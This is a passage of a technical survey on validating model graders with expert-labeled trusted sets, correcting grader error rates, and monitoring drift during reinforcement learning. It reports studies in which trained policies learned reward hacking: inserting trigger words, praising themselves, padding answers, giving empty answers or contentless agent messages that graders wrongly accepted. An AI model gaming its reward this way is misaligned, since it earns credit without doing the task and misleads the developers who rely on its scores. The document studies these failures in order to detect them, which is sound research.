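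They first recommend writing instructions for resolving ambiguity, for example by adding a "maybe" option for items where both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Failing that, developers should collect response sets, though these may take raters more effort. If forced-choice labels already exist, collecting response sets for a small sample of the same items can help. In the simulations, 100 such pairs worked almost as well as complete response sets. Developers who have only forced choices should compare the spread of human verdicts with the spread of the grader's verdicts over repeated runs, instead of comparing majorities. The method covers fixed sets of options, not continuous scores, and assumes that raters resolve ambiguity in similar ways.

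### A second opinion or another item

With a fixed budget, each second opinion means one fewer label on a new item. Suppose the budget covers 400 verdicts from experts who err independently on 10% of items. The developer could label 400 items once each, or have two experts label each item and a third break ties. The first two would disagree on 18% of items, so each item would take 2.18 verdicts on average and the budget would cover about 183 items. The labels would be wrong only 2.8% of the time, the same as with three votes on every item, because a third vote can't change the result when the first two agree.

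The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) when the developer uses the labels alone to estimate a policy's accuracy.

| Policy's true accuracy | 400 items, one verdict each | 183 items, third expert breaks ties |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.2 points | 3.7 points |
| 80% | 6.4 points | 3.5 points |
| 90% | 8.2 points | 3.3 points |

When a policy's accuracy is 60%, the experts' wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancel, so labeling more items is better than getting second opinions. For more accurate policies, most of the experts' mistakes are rejections of correct answers, so second opinions are worth getting.

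Single verdicts are better for choosing between two graders as long as the experts' errors are independent of the graders' errors. To detect the same difference in accuracy, the developer would need about 1.6 times as many verdicts with single verdicts as with perfect experts, and about 2.4 times as many with the tie-breaking plan.

Instead of a third vote, the developer can use adjudication, in which the two experts discuss the item or a senior colleague hears both arguments and decides. This takes longer, but it can work when voting fails, for example when only one expert knows about a relevant study. It can also reveal that the criterion is unclear. When the experts reasonably disagree, adjudication would only replace two opinions with a third, so adjudicators should be free to leave an item unresolved, as Zhai and colleagues did with 689 questions.

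Developers often save money by adjudicating only the items on which the grader and the experts disagree. This makes the grader look better than it is, because no one reviews the mistakes that the grader and the experts share. For example, one grader in the earlier table is 90% accurate and shares half its mistakes with the experts. It disagrees with them on 10% of items. Even if the adjudicators get every one of those right, the grader's measured accuracy will be 95%. To find the shared mistakes, the adjudicators also need to review a random sample of the items on which the grader and the experts agreed, without being told which items those are.

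## What happens when a model is trained against a validated grader

A developer who knows a grader's error rates can report an accurate average score even if the grader is mediocre. Training against the same grader is riskier because the algorithm rewards answers individually, so a policy can gain reward from grading mistakes that cancel out in the average.

### Why a corrected average doesn't correct the reward

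In the 200-answer table, the grader wrongly accepts 24 answers and wrongly rejects 12. An evaluator can subtract the 6-point average error and get the policy's score right. In training, though, the 24 wrong answers still receive a reward of 1 and the 12 correct ones receive 0. Subtracting 0.06 from every reward wouldn't help, because the algorithm compares answers and the differences between their rewards would stay the same.

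The developer could instead apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to each verdict. An accepted answer would receive a reward of (1 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 1.17, and a rejected one (0 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or −0.50. On average, correct answers would receive 1 and wrong answers 0, as they should. But each of the 24 wrong answers that the grader accepted would receive 1.17, the same as an accepted correct answer.

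In GRPO, this correction has no effect if the developer applies it to the raw rewards, because GRPO subtracts the average reward for the prompt and divides by the standard deviation, which undoes this kind of rescaling. Gupta and Joshi describe two methods that avoid the problem by applying the correction after this normalization. Cai and colleagues' version needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimated during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second, small grader. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated error rates from a labeled calibration sample, which serves as a trusted set, and gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics.

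Both methods assume that the grader is equally likely to err on every correct answer, and equally likely to err on every wrong one. Zhu and Kang broke that assumption by using reference answers from the model's own mistakes. The false-negative correction then failed even when they supplied the true error rates. No study in the survey tested either method against grading errors that a policy can learn to cause.

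### Random errors and exploitable errors

Gupta and Joshi call a grading error random if, once we know whether the answer is correct, the error is unrelated to the answer's content. An error is systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

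Policies can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions (a J of 0.20), Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

Exploitable errors can do far more damage, even when they are much rarer at first. The grader from the earlier example accepts any answer that claims to have double-checked the facts. A wrong answer with that claim earns 1, while a correct answer without it earns 0.90 on average, so the policy gains more from adding the claim than from being right. If the claim worked only half the time, a wrong answer with it would earn 0.50 on average, and a policy that could answer correctly would earn more by doing so than by relying on the claim.

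Egashira and colleagues trained a policy on arithmetic tasks with errors planted in the grader. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Li and colleagues trained against an ordinary model grader with no planted errors. Five of their ten mathematics runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the grader accepted.

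Some systematic errors are harmless because the policy can't exploit them. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on programming problems whose tests passed some faulty programs. The training reward was about eight points higher, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the wrongful passes didn't become more common over 800 steps.

A trusted set of 200 answers shows how often the grader errs on those answers, but not why. Two graders with the same J can therefore have very different effects in training. The error rates may also change as the policy improves. In the earlier example, specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17, but that grader had no reference answers and no model was being trained against it. Gupta and Joshi say that no one has yet directly measured, during training, how much checks on a fixed set of answers understate exploitable errors.

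Using a correct grader occasionally only partly solves the problem. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one on every tenth step turned a permanent plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse took a correct grader on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. Experts could not label half of all training answers, so a trusted set has to help in another way, such as by exposing the trigger early enough for someone to fix the grader.

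### A weak grader and a strong grader compared

Policies often improve for a while before they start to exploit a grader. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) credits Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton with establishing this pattern in 2022. In the 2022 study, as a policy trained against a reward model (a model trained to score answers), its quality by a better measure rose and then fell.

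Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the same pattern with rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field they ran the training twice, changing only the grader.

The graders were chosen by comparing candidates with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on the untrained policy's answers. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with this reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields. In medicine, the weak grader wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly denied credit for 6.8%. Because these errors partly offset each other, its average pass rate was only 3.5 percentage points too high, which made it look more accurate than it was.

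To see what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues tested it every 25 steps on 300 prompts per field. They looked at criteria that the grader credited at this test but had not credited at the last one, and defined

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

If the grader newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, had the same problem in medicine, where the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

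Part of each figure may not reflect exploitation. The policy writes a new answer at every test, so some criteria gain credit only because the grader's verdict varies. Suppose this variation adds ten mistaken credits at each test, while correct new credits fall from 15 to 5 as the policy runs out of easy improvements. The share of new credits that are mistaken would rise from 40% to 67%, even though the policy had not learned to exploit the grader.

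That can't be the whole explanation, because the policy also got worse on an outside test. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations graded by GPT-4.1, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of what it had gained. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score. Each result comes from a single training run, and the decline is only 1.5 points, so another run might have peaked at a different time or declined less.

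The policy exploited ordinary leniency in grading rather than an unusual loophole. About 36% of the mistaken credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion, 35% to answers that never made the credited claim, and 29% to answers that were merely on a related topic. The strong grader made about one-seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training.

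Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs neither a panel nor experts. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely the same policy would have been to write those answers without the rubric. This likelihood should rise as the policy learns what the rubric requires. With the weak grader, it stopped rising partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the grader's scores were still climbing. The likelihood tracked the panel's scores closely in all four main runs and for both larger policies. But it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric is good.

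### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A better grader reduced the harm from faults the rubric didn't mention, but didn't eliminate it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong grader against the untrained model, again using their three panel models as judges. The judges chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but chose the untrained model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without a rubric.

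The trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness on a seven-point scale but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. They were also 2.8 times as long. When answers were judged without a rubric, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science after training with the weak grader, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong grader. In a sample of the rubrics, about 90% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% went to being correct or leaving something out. Adding material therefore nearly always raised the score, even when some of it was false.

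The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the reversal. The judges were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. Still, giving longer answers with more false claims is a real fault in medical advice.

The same policy's score on HealthBench went up, so HealthBench did not reveal the problem. About three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics is also on criteria that reward including content. A trusted set would not reveal the problem either if experts only checked whether each criterion was met, because they would agree with the grader. To find the fault, experts would have to judge some whole answers without the rubric.

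### Cheap graders that trained good policies

Plesner and colleagues reached a much more encouraging conclusion. They screened 52 models as graders, picked 12 that ranged from very poor to strong, and used them to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on legal and financial questions. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 served as the reference for measuring the graders' accuracy and scoring the trained models.

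The table shows HealthBench results for nine of the 12 graders, on a mix of hard and ordinary questions.

| Grader | Accuracy against reference models | Score of 8B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 120B | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
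| Grok 4.20 | 0.78 | 0.46 | no result |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| No training | | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Gemma 4 26B did best overall. Across all three fields, the 8B policies trained with it scored an average of one point below those trained with the best grader in each comparison, and grading cost 98.8% less than with the reference models. Choosing the cheapest grader with an accuracy of at least 0.80 cut the cost by 99.7% but lost 2.7 points on average and 6.2 on the mixed HealthBench questions.

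These savings come from using Gemma 4 26B, which Plesner and colleagues picked after seeing how the policies trained with it had turned out. A developer starting from scratch couldn't have known to choose it. They also never trained a policy with the expensive reference models, so "good enough" means close to the best of the graders they tried.

The results were also much worse for the smallest policy. Only three of 11 graders clearly improved its score on the mixed questions, and seven lowered it. GPT oss 20B, one of the more accurate graders, was among the seven. From the scores on hard questions and the published weighting, the policy trained with it must have risen from 0.08 to 0.21 on hard questions and fallen from about 0.42 to 0.29 on ordinary ones. (There were only 40 ordinary questions, so the size of that fall is uncertain.)

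With the Qwen3 8B grader excluded, graders' accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation in scores associated with the choice of grader. But accuracy did not predict the worst failure. Qwen3 8B was nearly as accurate as Gemma 4 26B, yet every policy trained with Qwen3 8B ended up far worse than an untrained one, for reasons Plesner and colleagues could not explain.

The true link between grader accuracy and the policies' scores may be stronger than it looks, because chance variation in both would hide some of it. The accuracy figures come from 40 questions with about 450 criteria, and the scores come from 140 questions and usually one training run.

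### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the conflict between the two studies comes from equating cheap graders with weak ones. GPT OSS 20B was the cheapest grader that Plesner and colleagues recommended, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that it agreed with their own panel 90% to 91% of the time, close to the rate for their strong grader and well above the rate for GPT-4o-mini. The accuracy figures in the two studies aren't comparable, because Plesner and colleagues' reference models agreed with one another on only 84% to 91% of criteria. A grader with an accuracy of 0.85 therefore agreed with those models about as often as they agreed with each other.

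Plesner and colleagues also stopped training much earlier. Their HealthBench runs lasted 100 steps and used about 96,000 answers. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-grader policy peaked at step 200, after roughly 400,000 answers, estimated from their number of prompts and passes through the data. If that run had stopped at step 100, the policy would still have been improving.

The two studies used different policies, but this probably matters less. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, the largest policy Plesner and colleagues used, against GPT-4o-mini, Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference. On hard HealthBench questions, the policy's score from Sonnet peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. An evaluator who measured the gap early and kept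 subtracting 29 points would have ended up overstating the policy's score by 15 points.

On science questions, Sonnet's scores fell by more than 21 points from their peak. Yang and colleagues correctly argue that a fixed bias in either grader would shift its curve but could not make one curve fall while the other rose. They acknowledge that the divergence alone can't rule out a reference model whose errors change along with the policy.

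The type of error would matter too, but Plesner and colleagues did not test for exploitation. In their legal and financial runs, answers grew from around 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) to nearly the 5,000-token limit with every grader. The longer answers could be more thorough, or they could be padded in the way Mahmoud and colleagues observed.

Even so, the two teams' results are more similar than their conclusions. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, training against the weak grader still improved the policy on HealthBench, by roughly half as much as training against the strong grader. Plesner and colleagues' rule of choosing the cheapest grader above 0.80 captured 46% of the improvement available from the best grader on the mixed HealthBench questions. Mahmoud and colleagues described losing about half the improvement as reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task better),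 while Plesner and colleagues included a similar loss in an average that looked acceptable.

Planted errors give better evidence about timing because the researcher knows what the policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with a normal grader plus a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as praising its own answer. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478, and after step 100 in four of the six. One policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

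The delay depended on which answers already had the feature. If it was about as common in good answers as in bad ones, the policy was exploiting it by step 116. If its odds of appearing in a good answer were only about half as high, exploitation took more than 450 steps to begin. A grader with such a fault could pass a 100-step trial and still ruin a longer run. (Steps in different studies can involve different numbers of answers, so 100 is no general threshold.)

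Yang and colleagues tried to slow exploitation by changing the reward. At every step, their method drops a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria and scores all the answers to a prompt on the rest, so a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer earns credit every time. In science, dropping about half the criteria raised the 8B policy's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, and the score fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5. The peak was only about two points higher. The method slowed the decline but didn't stop it, so a developer would still need an outside check to know when to stop training.

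### Graders that people had checked

*PROBE* shows what can happen when nobody checks a grader against human judgments before training. The model being trained was an auditor that chatted with a flight-booking assistant and tried to make it break its operator's rules. For four of the 20 rules, the reward depended on a model grader that had been tested only for consistency. The human check described earlier came after training, and the grader matched the annotators, two of the researchers, on 39.6% of the items.

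One of these rules required the assistant to ask for confirmation before changing a booking. During training with GRPO, the number of violations the grader flagged rose from 133 to 302, but a fixed software check confirmed none of them. The number of flags didn't increase with DPO, a method that learns only from which attempts scored best and worst. Consistency was the wrong thing to test, because a grader can make the same mistake every time.

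The damage was limited because software already checked the other 16 rules. The researchers replaced the grader with software checks on the remaining four and found that the best auditors had uncovered violations of 55% of the rules, not 60%. The ranking of methods stayed the same.

A grader that agrees closely with people isn't necessarily safe to train against either. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for AI agents that use simulated phone apps. When an agent's action changes something, the grader compares it with a reference action, using a language model to check free text. On 450 records of agent runs, the grader agreed with human labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the records it accepted were true successes.

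When Froger and colleagues trained an agent against an initial version of the grader, the agent learned to send messages that had no useful content but caused the grader's language model to accept them by mistake. They fixed this by adding a check on the style of the message. The grader's 98% agreement with human labels may have been measured after this fix, so the case doesn't prove that a grader with such high agreement was exploitable. But the labeled records came from agents that had not trained against the grader, so they were unlikely to contain the trick, and the unrepaired grader could have scored just as well on them.

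### Stronger models in place of experts

Most of these training studies measure a policy's quality with a reference panel of stronger models instead of experts, so they don't have a trusted set in the strict sense. A panel that shares the grader's mistakes will miss some of the exploitation. If the panel makes different mistakes on longer or more polished answers, its scores may show a decline that experts wouldn't see.

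A policy can also learn to write answers that the reference model scores too highly. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained with reasoning models as graders learned to do this. Because the reference model's scores rose too, the policies didn't seem to be exploiting the graders. The policies' answers also won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their graders with experts, using about 3,200 labeled criteria in each field. The weak grader had a macro-F1 of 0.763 in medicine and 0.745 in science. The strong grader scored 0.802 and 0.801, and the panel's unanimous verdicts scored 0.805 and 0.803. Measured against the experts' labels, the panel was hardly better than the strong grader it was checking. When the panel rejected a criterion that the strong grader had credited, experts might have agreed with either one. The steady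 exploitation rate of 15% to 28% under that grader could therefore be mostly legitimate disagreement.

The experts rated the weak grader below both, which supports the main comparison. But the labeled answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from the policy in training, so they can't show whether experts would have seen that policy's later answers get worse.

Plesner and colleagues had two specialists in rubric data review 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts, and neither found a mistake. Even if all 50 were right, the true error rate could be as high as 6%. The reviewers also knew what Opus had decided. Physicians often disagree about HealthBench cases, so the absence of any objections suggests that the reviewers accepted Opus's verdict when they were unsure.

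The evidence that policies exploit graders doesn't depend on these panels. Egashira and colleagues used arithmetic problems with known answers, Wang and colleagues planted the fault themselves, and a software check exposed the false flags in *PROBE*. It has not been shown whether training against an ordinary, imperfect grader makes answers worse by experts' standards in a field such as medicine, or by how much.

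Mahmoud and colleagues' central medical finding is that the share of mistaken new credits rose from 39% to 65% under the weak grader and stayed flat under the strong one. Physicians could test this by labeling 200 new credits from the start and 200 from the end of each run, without knowing which were which. That would measure each share to within about seven points. At twelve minutes a label, the 800 labels would take 160 hours.

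## Checking that errors on the trusted set match errors on training data

A developer who corrects a score or approves a grader relies on error rates that experts measured on old answers. Training changes the answers, so the developer has to check whether those rates still hold. Some checks take almost no effort and others take days of expert time, but the easier ones can miss the most harmful changes.

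### A different mix of answers or different errors

Suppose the 200 answers in the running example's trusted set include 150 short ones and 50 long ones. On the short answers, the grader wrongly accepts nine and wrongly rejects nine, so its pass rate is correct. On the long answers, it wrongly accepts 15 and wrongly rejects three, so its pass rate is 24 points too high. Over the whole set, its pass rate is 6 points too high, as before.

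The table shows two ways in which training could make the 6-point correction wrong.

| | Share of long answers | Grader's excess on short answers | Grader's excess on long answers | True overall excess | Excess estimated by reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted set | 25% | 0 | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| Policy writes more long answers | 75% | 0 | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| Policy pads its long answers | 25% | 0 | 48 | 12 | 6 |

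If the only change is that the policy writes more long answers, the developer can count them without an expert, give the old labels on long answers more weight, and get the right correction. But if the policy learns to pad its long answers with material that the grader wrongly credits, the share of long answers stays the same. Reweighting by length then changes nothing, and the correction is 6 points too small no matter how many old labels there are.

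Whether reweighting can work depends partly on what the developer records. If the developer had recorded padding as well as length, and the trusted set contained enough padded answers, reweighting could have corrected for the padding too. Reweighting fails when nobody has measured the relevant feature, or when the old answers don't have it.

The Rogan–Gladen correction handles one kind of change in the mix, a change in the share of correct answers. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, confirmed this on real votes from Chatbot Arena. When they changed the share of one verdict in the labeled data from about 51% to 30% or 70%, Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below one point, while a method that converts grader scores directly into expected expert scores was off by 14 points. They changed only the mix of labeled votes, so the test doesn't show what happens when a policy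 learns to cause new errors.

Reward models, which are trained specifically to score answers, have the same problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers is the best available approximation only for those answers. As the policy moves away from them, the approximation generally gets worse, even with unlimited training data from the starting policy.

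### Checks that need no new labels

The easiest check is to compare simple features of the old and new answers, such as length, format, topic and the grader's pass rate. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, also recommends tracking how often different graders disagree and looking for answers with unusually high rewards but little independent support.

These comparisons can show that something has changed, but often not what. If the raw pass rate in the running example rises from 66% to 70%, the policy's accuracy may have risen from 60% to 67%, or it may have stayed at 60% while the grader's specificity on the policy's answers fell from 0.70 to 0.60.

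A more thorough check is to train a classifier to tell old answers from new ones and test it on answers it hasn't seen. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen new answer a higher "new" score than a randomly chosen old one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

A high AUROC may come from a harmless difference, such as an opening phrase that the new policy often uses but that has no effect on the grader's verdicts. A low AUROC doesn't rule out a problem, because the classifier may not use the feature that matters. The most useful check is to read the answers that the classifier scores as most likely to be new, since they show what the policy has started doing.

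The developer can then use the existing expert labels to compare the grader's error rates between groups. If the rates are similar for short and long answers, a change in length alone shouldn't matter much. But estimates from small groups are imprecise. With only 50 long answers, the 24-point excess has a margin of error of about 15 points. A developer who compares 20 groupings at the usual 5% significance level should also expect about one false alarm.

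None of these checks can directly detect new grading errors. Feature comparisons and classifiers don't use correctness labels, and the group comparison uses only errors on old answers. To find the grader's errors on the current policy's answers, someone has to determine which of those answers are wrong.

### Reweighting the trusted set

When only the mix of answers has changed, the developer can use importance weighting, which weights each old answer by how common similar answers are in the new data relative to the old. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) notes that estimating these weights requires no new labels, because they depend only on the features of the two sets.

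The developer can calculate the weights from the classifier's predicted odds that an answer is new. Suppose the classifier is trained on equal numbers of old and new answers, with length as its only input. In the example where the share of long answers rises from 25% to 75%, a long answer has a 75% chance of being new. The odds are 0.75/0.25, so each long answer in the trusted set gets a weight of 3. By the same calculation, each short answer gets a weight of 1/3.

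Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend PPI to data whose mix has changed, drawing on methods for missing data. For an average, the weighted version of PPI can be written as

estimate = raw pass rate on new answers + weighted average of (expert − grader) on the trusted set

If the grader accepts 80% of the new answers, ordinary PPI subtracts 6 points and gives 74%. The weighted version subtracts 18 points and gives 62%, which is correct if the grader's errors on each kind of answer haven't changed.

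Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the 50 long answers now carry three-quarters of the weight. A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 86, so the weighted estimate from 200 labels is about as precise as one from 86 equally weighted labels.

*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a common compromise of raising the weights to a power below 1. Taking square roots raises the effective sample size in the example to 150 but reduces the correction from 18 points to 12. The best power depends on things the developer usually doesn't know, such as how noisy the data are and how accurate the weights are.

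No weighting scheme can help if the trusted set has no answers like the new ones, and weighting can help only a little if there are very few. In the earlier example of a grader that accepts any answer claiming to have double-checked the facts, only one of the 80 wrong answers in the trusted set made that claim. If the new policy makes it in every answer, the specificity estimate will depend entirely on that one wrong answer.

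Landesberg and Narayan ran into this problem when scoring several policies using recorded answers from Llama 3.3 70B. They weighted each answer by how much more likely the policy being scored was to write it than the original policy. For a policy that differed only in its instructions, the effective sample size was initially 0.6% of the actual sample, and smoothing the weights raised it to 95%. But across all the policies, the smoothed method ranked pairs correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, because smoothing couldn't change how rarely the recorded answers resembled what the other policies typically wrote.

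Lack of overlap was one cause, and unreliable likelihood calculations were another. Even a copy of the original policy had an effective sample size of only 26% before smoothing. Generating new answers from each policy and using a small labeled sample to convert the grader's scores worked much better, ordering about 94% of pairs correctly.

Weighting on a few simple features makes overlap more likely. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) tested this on medical answers with a small classifier whose only inputs were lengths and summaries of an automated factuality score. Reweighting brought the method's error rates closer to their targets. But the researchers had created the shift by sorting answers on a factuality score of the same kind, so the classifier had the right feature. With a real policy, using few features risks missing a change like padding,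 while using the full text may leave no overlap.

### Calibrating a grader for many groups at once

If the grader's scores are accurate within every group, they stay accurate when the mix of groups changes. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) introduces CaLLM, a method that tries to achieve accuracy within every group for graders that choose the better of two answers and state their confidence.

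A grader is calibrated if, when it prefers an answer with 80% confidence, people agree 80% of the time. A grader can be calibrated on average but not within particular groups of answers. For example, people might agree with its 80%-confidence choices only 70% of the time when the chosen answer is much longer, and 90% of the time when it is shorter. If a new policy writes longer answers, the 80% figure will no longer be right on average. Multicalibration adjusts the grader's scores until they are approximately calibrated within each of many overlapping groups.

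CaLLM does this without changing the grader. It takes the grader's original confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ, then uses human labels to search for groups in which the confidence is systematically too high or too low. The developer can also name groups in advance. The method provably limits the bias in any group whose errors can be recovered from the summary, even if nobody named the group.

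Tests of CaLLM on five sets of comparisons covered bias from the order of the answers, their length, and whether they came from the grader's own model family. CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of 14 tests. The median reductions in error were about 64% for order, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Naming the groups reduced the length error by about another third. The grader also agreed with people more often, by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

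These results required a lot of labels. The error for answer order fell to 2.8% on the largest dataset, which had 73,900 comparisons, but was still 13.4% on the smallest, which had 709. Even on the smallest dataset, the method learned from about 570 labels at a time, nearly three times as many as in the running example. Small groups are also hard to correct, and the method may not protect groups that are missing from the labeled data.

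The tests used different parts of the same datasets for calibration and evaluation, so they don't show how CaLLM performs when a policy changes during training. CaLLM should help when the mix of familiar answers changes, but it can't learn about errors that first appear after the experts finish labeling.

### Labeling a fresh sample

To measure new errors, the developer can draw a random sample of the current policy's answers and have experts label them. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels for each new policy. They used labels on one policy's answers to recalibrate a cheap grader's scores, then checked whether the average error was still zero on four other policies. Three passed. The fourth, which they had instructed to give unhelpful answers, failed because its recalibrated scores were on average 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

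GPT-5 supplied the labels in that test, so the test shows that the procedure can work but not that the scores matched expert opinion. An error of 0.31 is also easy to detect. With the running example's grader and 100 fresh labels, the average error can be estimated only to within about eight points, so a policy could pass the check with a score several points too high.

When the grader's verdicts serve as rewards, false acceptances are a particular concern, so the developer might have experts check only accepted answers. Suppose they read 60, drawn at random, and find none wrong. If 5% of all accepted answers were wrong, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 4.9%. For any sample with no errors, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 answers with no errors, or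 about 60 hours of work at twelve minutes each.

A grader can be bad even if at most 4.9% of the answers it accepts are wrong, because that share is not its false-positive rate. If the policy is 90% accurate and the grader's sensitivity is 0.90, a limit of 4.9% still allows the grader to accept 41% of wrong answers. The example grader accepts 30% of them, and a sample of 60 answers it accepted would contain no wrong ones about 11% of the time. Specificity also depends on the wrong answers that the grader rejected, which this check leaves out.

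Small samples are much better at finding an exploit that has become common than one that is still rare. If 10% of accepted answers are wrong because of the same trick, a random sample of 29 accepted answers has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the trick accounted for only 1%, the same chance would require 299 answers. An expert still has to notice the error, which may be hard if the trick also fools people.

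The new answers a policy produces during training don't always bring new grader errors. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on rewards from a grader that estimated the probability that each answer was correct. All 25,600 answers in each run could be checked against an answer key. The average reward stayed four to six points below the policy's true accuracy throughout. But the runs lasted only 100 steps, and in several experiments described earlier, policies began exploiting their graders later than that.

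### Labeling only suspicious answers

Showing experts only the answers that look suspicious saves expensive time and is a good way to find faults, but it gives a poor estimate of how common faults are overall.

Suppose a filter flags 100 of 1,000 accepted answers. Experts read 50 of the flagged answers and find 15 wrong, or 30%. They also read a random 50 of the 900 unflagged answers and find 3 wrong, or 6%. The flagged sample alone would greatly overstate the error rate among all accepted answers, and combining the two samples gives 18%, which is also too high.

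As in active labeling, the developer can correct this by weighting each error by one divided by the answer's chance of selection. Flagged answers had a 1/2 chance, so their 15 errors count as 30. Unflagged answers had a 1/18 chance, so their three errors count as 54. The estimate is therefore 84 wrong answers out of 1,000, or 8.4%. It is still imprecise, because one more error found among the unflagged answers would add 1.8 percentage points.

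Expert labels can be used to estimate the overall error rate only if every answer had a known, nonzero chance of being selected for review. No formula can recover that rate if the experts read only flagged answers or picked whichever ones they happened to notice.

### Checking repeatedly during training

A single check has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm at the usual significance level. If the developer checks every 25 steps of a 450-step run with fresh samples, the 18 checks have a 60% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

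In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a monitor that repeats a standard test at the 5% level after every new observation. Although nothing had changed, the monitor raised an alarm in 75% of runs on chatbot answers and 67% of runs on summaries.

If the developer knows the number of checks in advance, the simplest solution is to make each one stricter. For all 18 upper limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs a 99.7% confidence level. A sample of 60 accepted answers with no errors would then give an upper limit of 9.3% instead of 4.9%.

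Sequential methods let the developer check as often as necessary and stop at any time. One type works like a series of bets. Suppose the developer wants an alarm if more than 5% of accepted answers are wrong, and starts with an imaginary dollar. Each time an expert labels a randomly drawn accepted answer, the developer multiplies the total by 2.9 if the answer is wrong and by 0.9 if it is correct. At an error rate of exactly 5%, the total stays the same on average, since 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1. The chance that it ever reaches $20 is then at most 1/20, no matter how long the checking continues.

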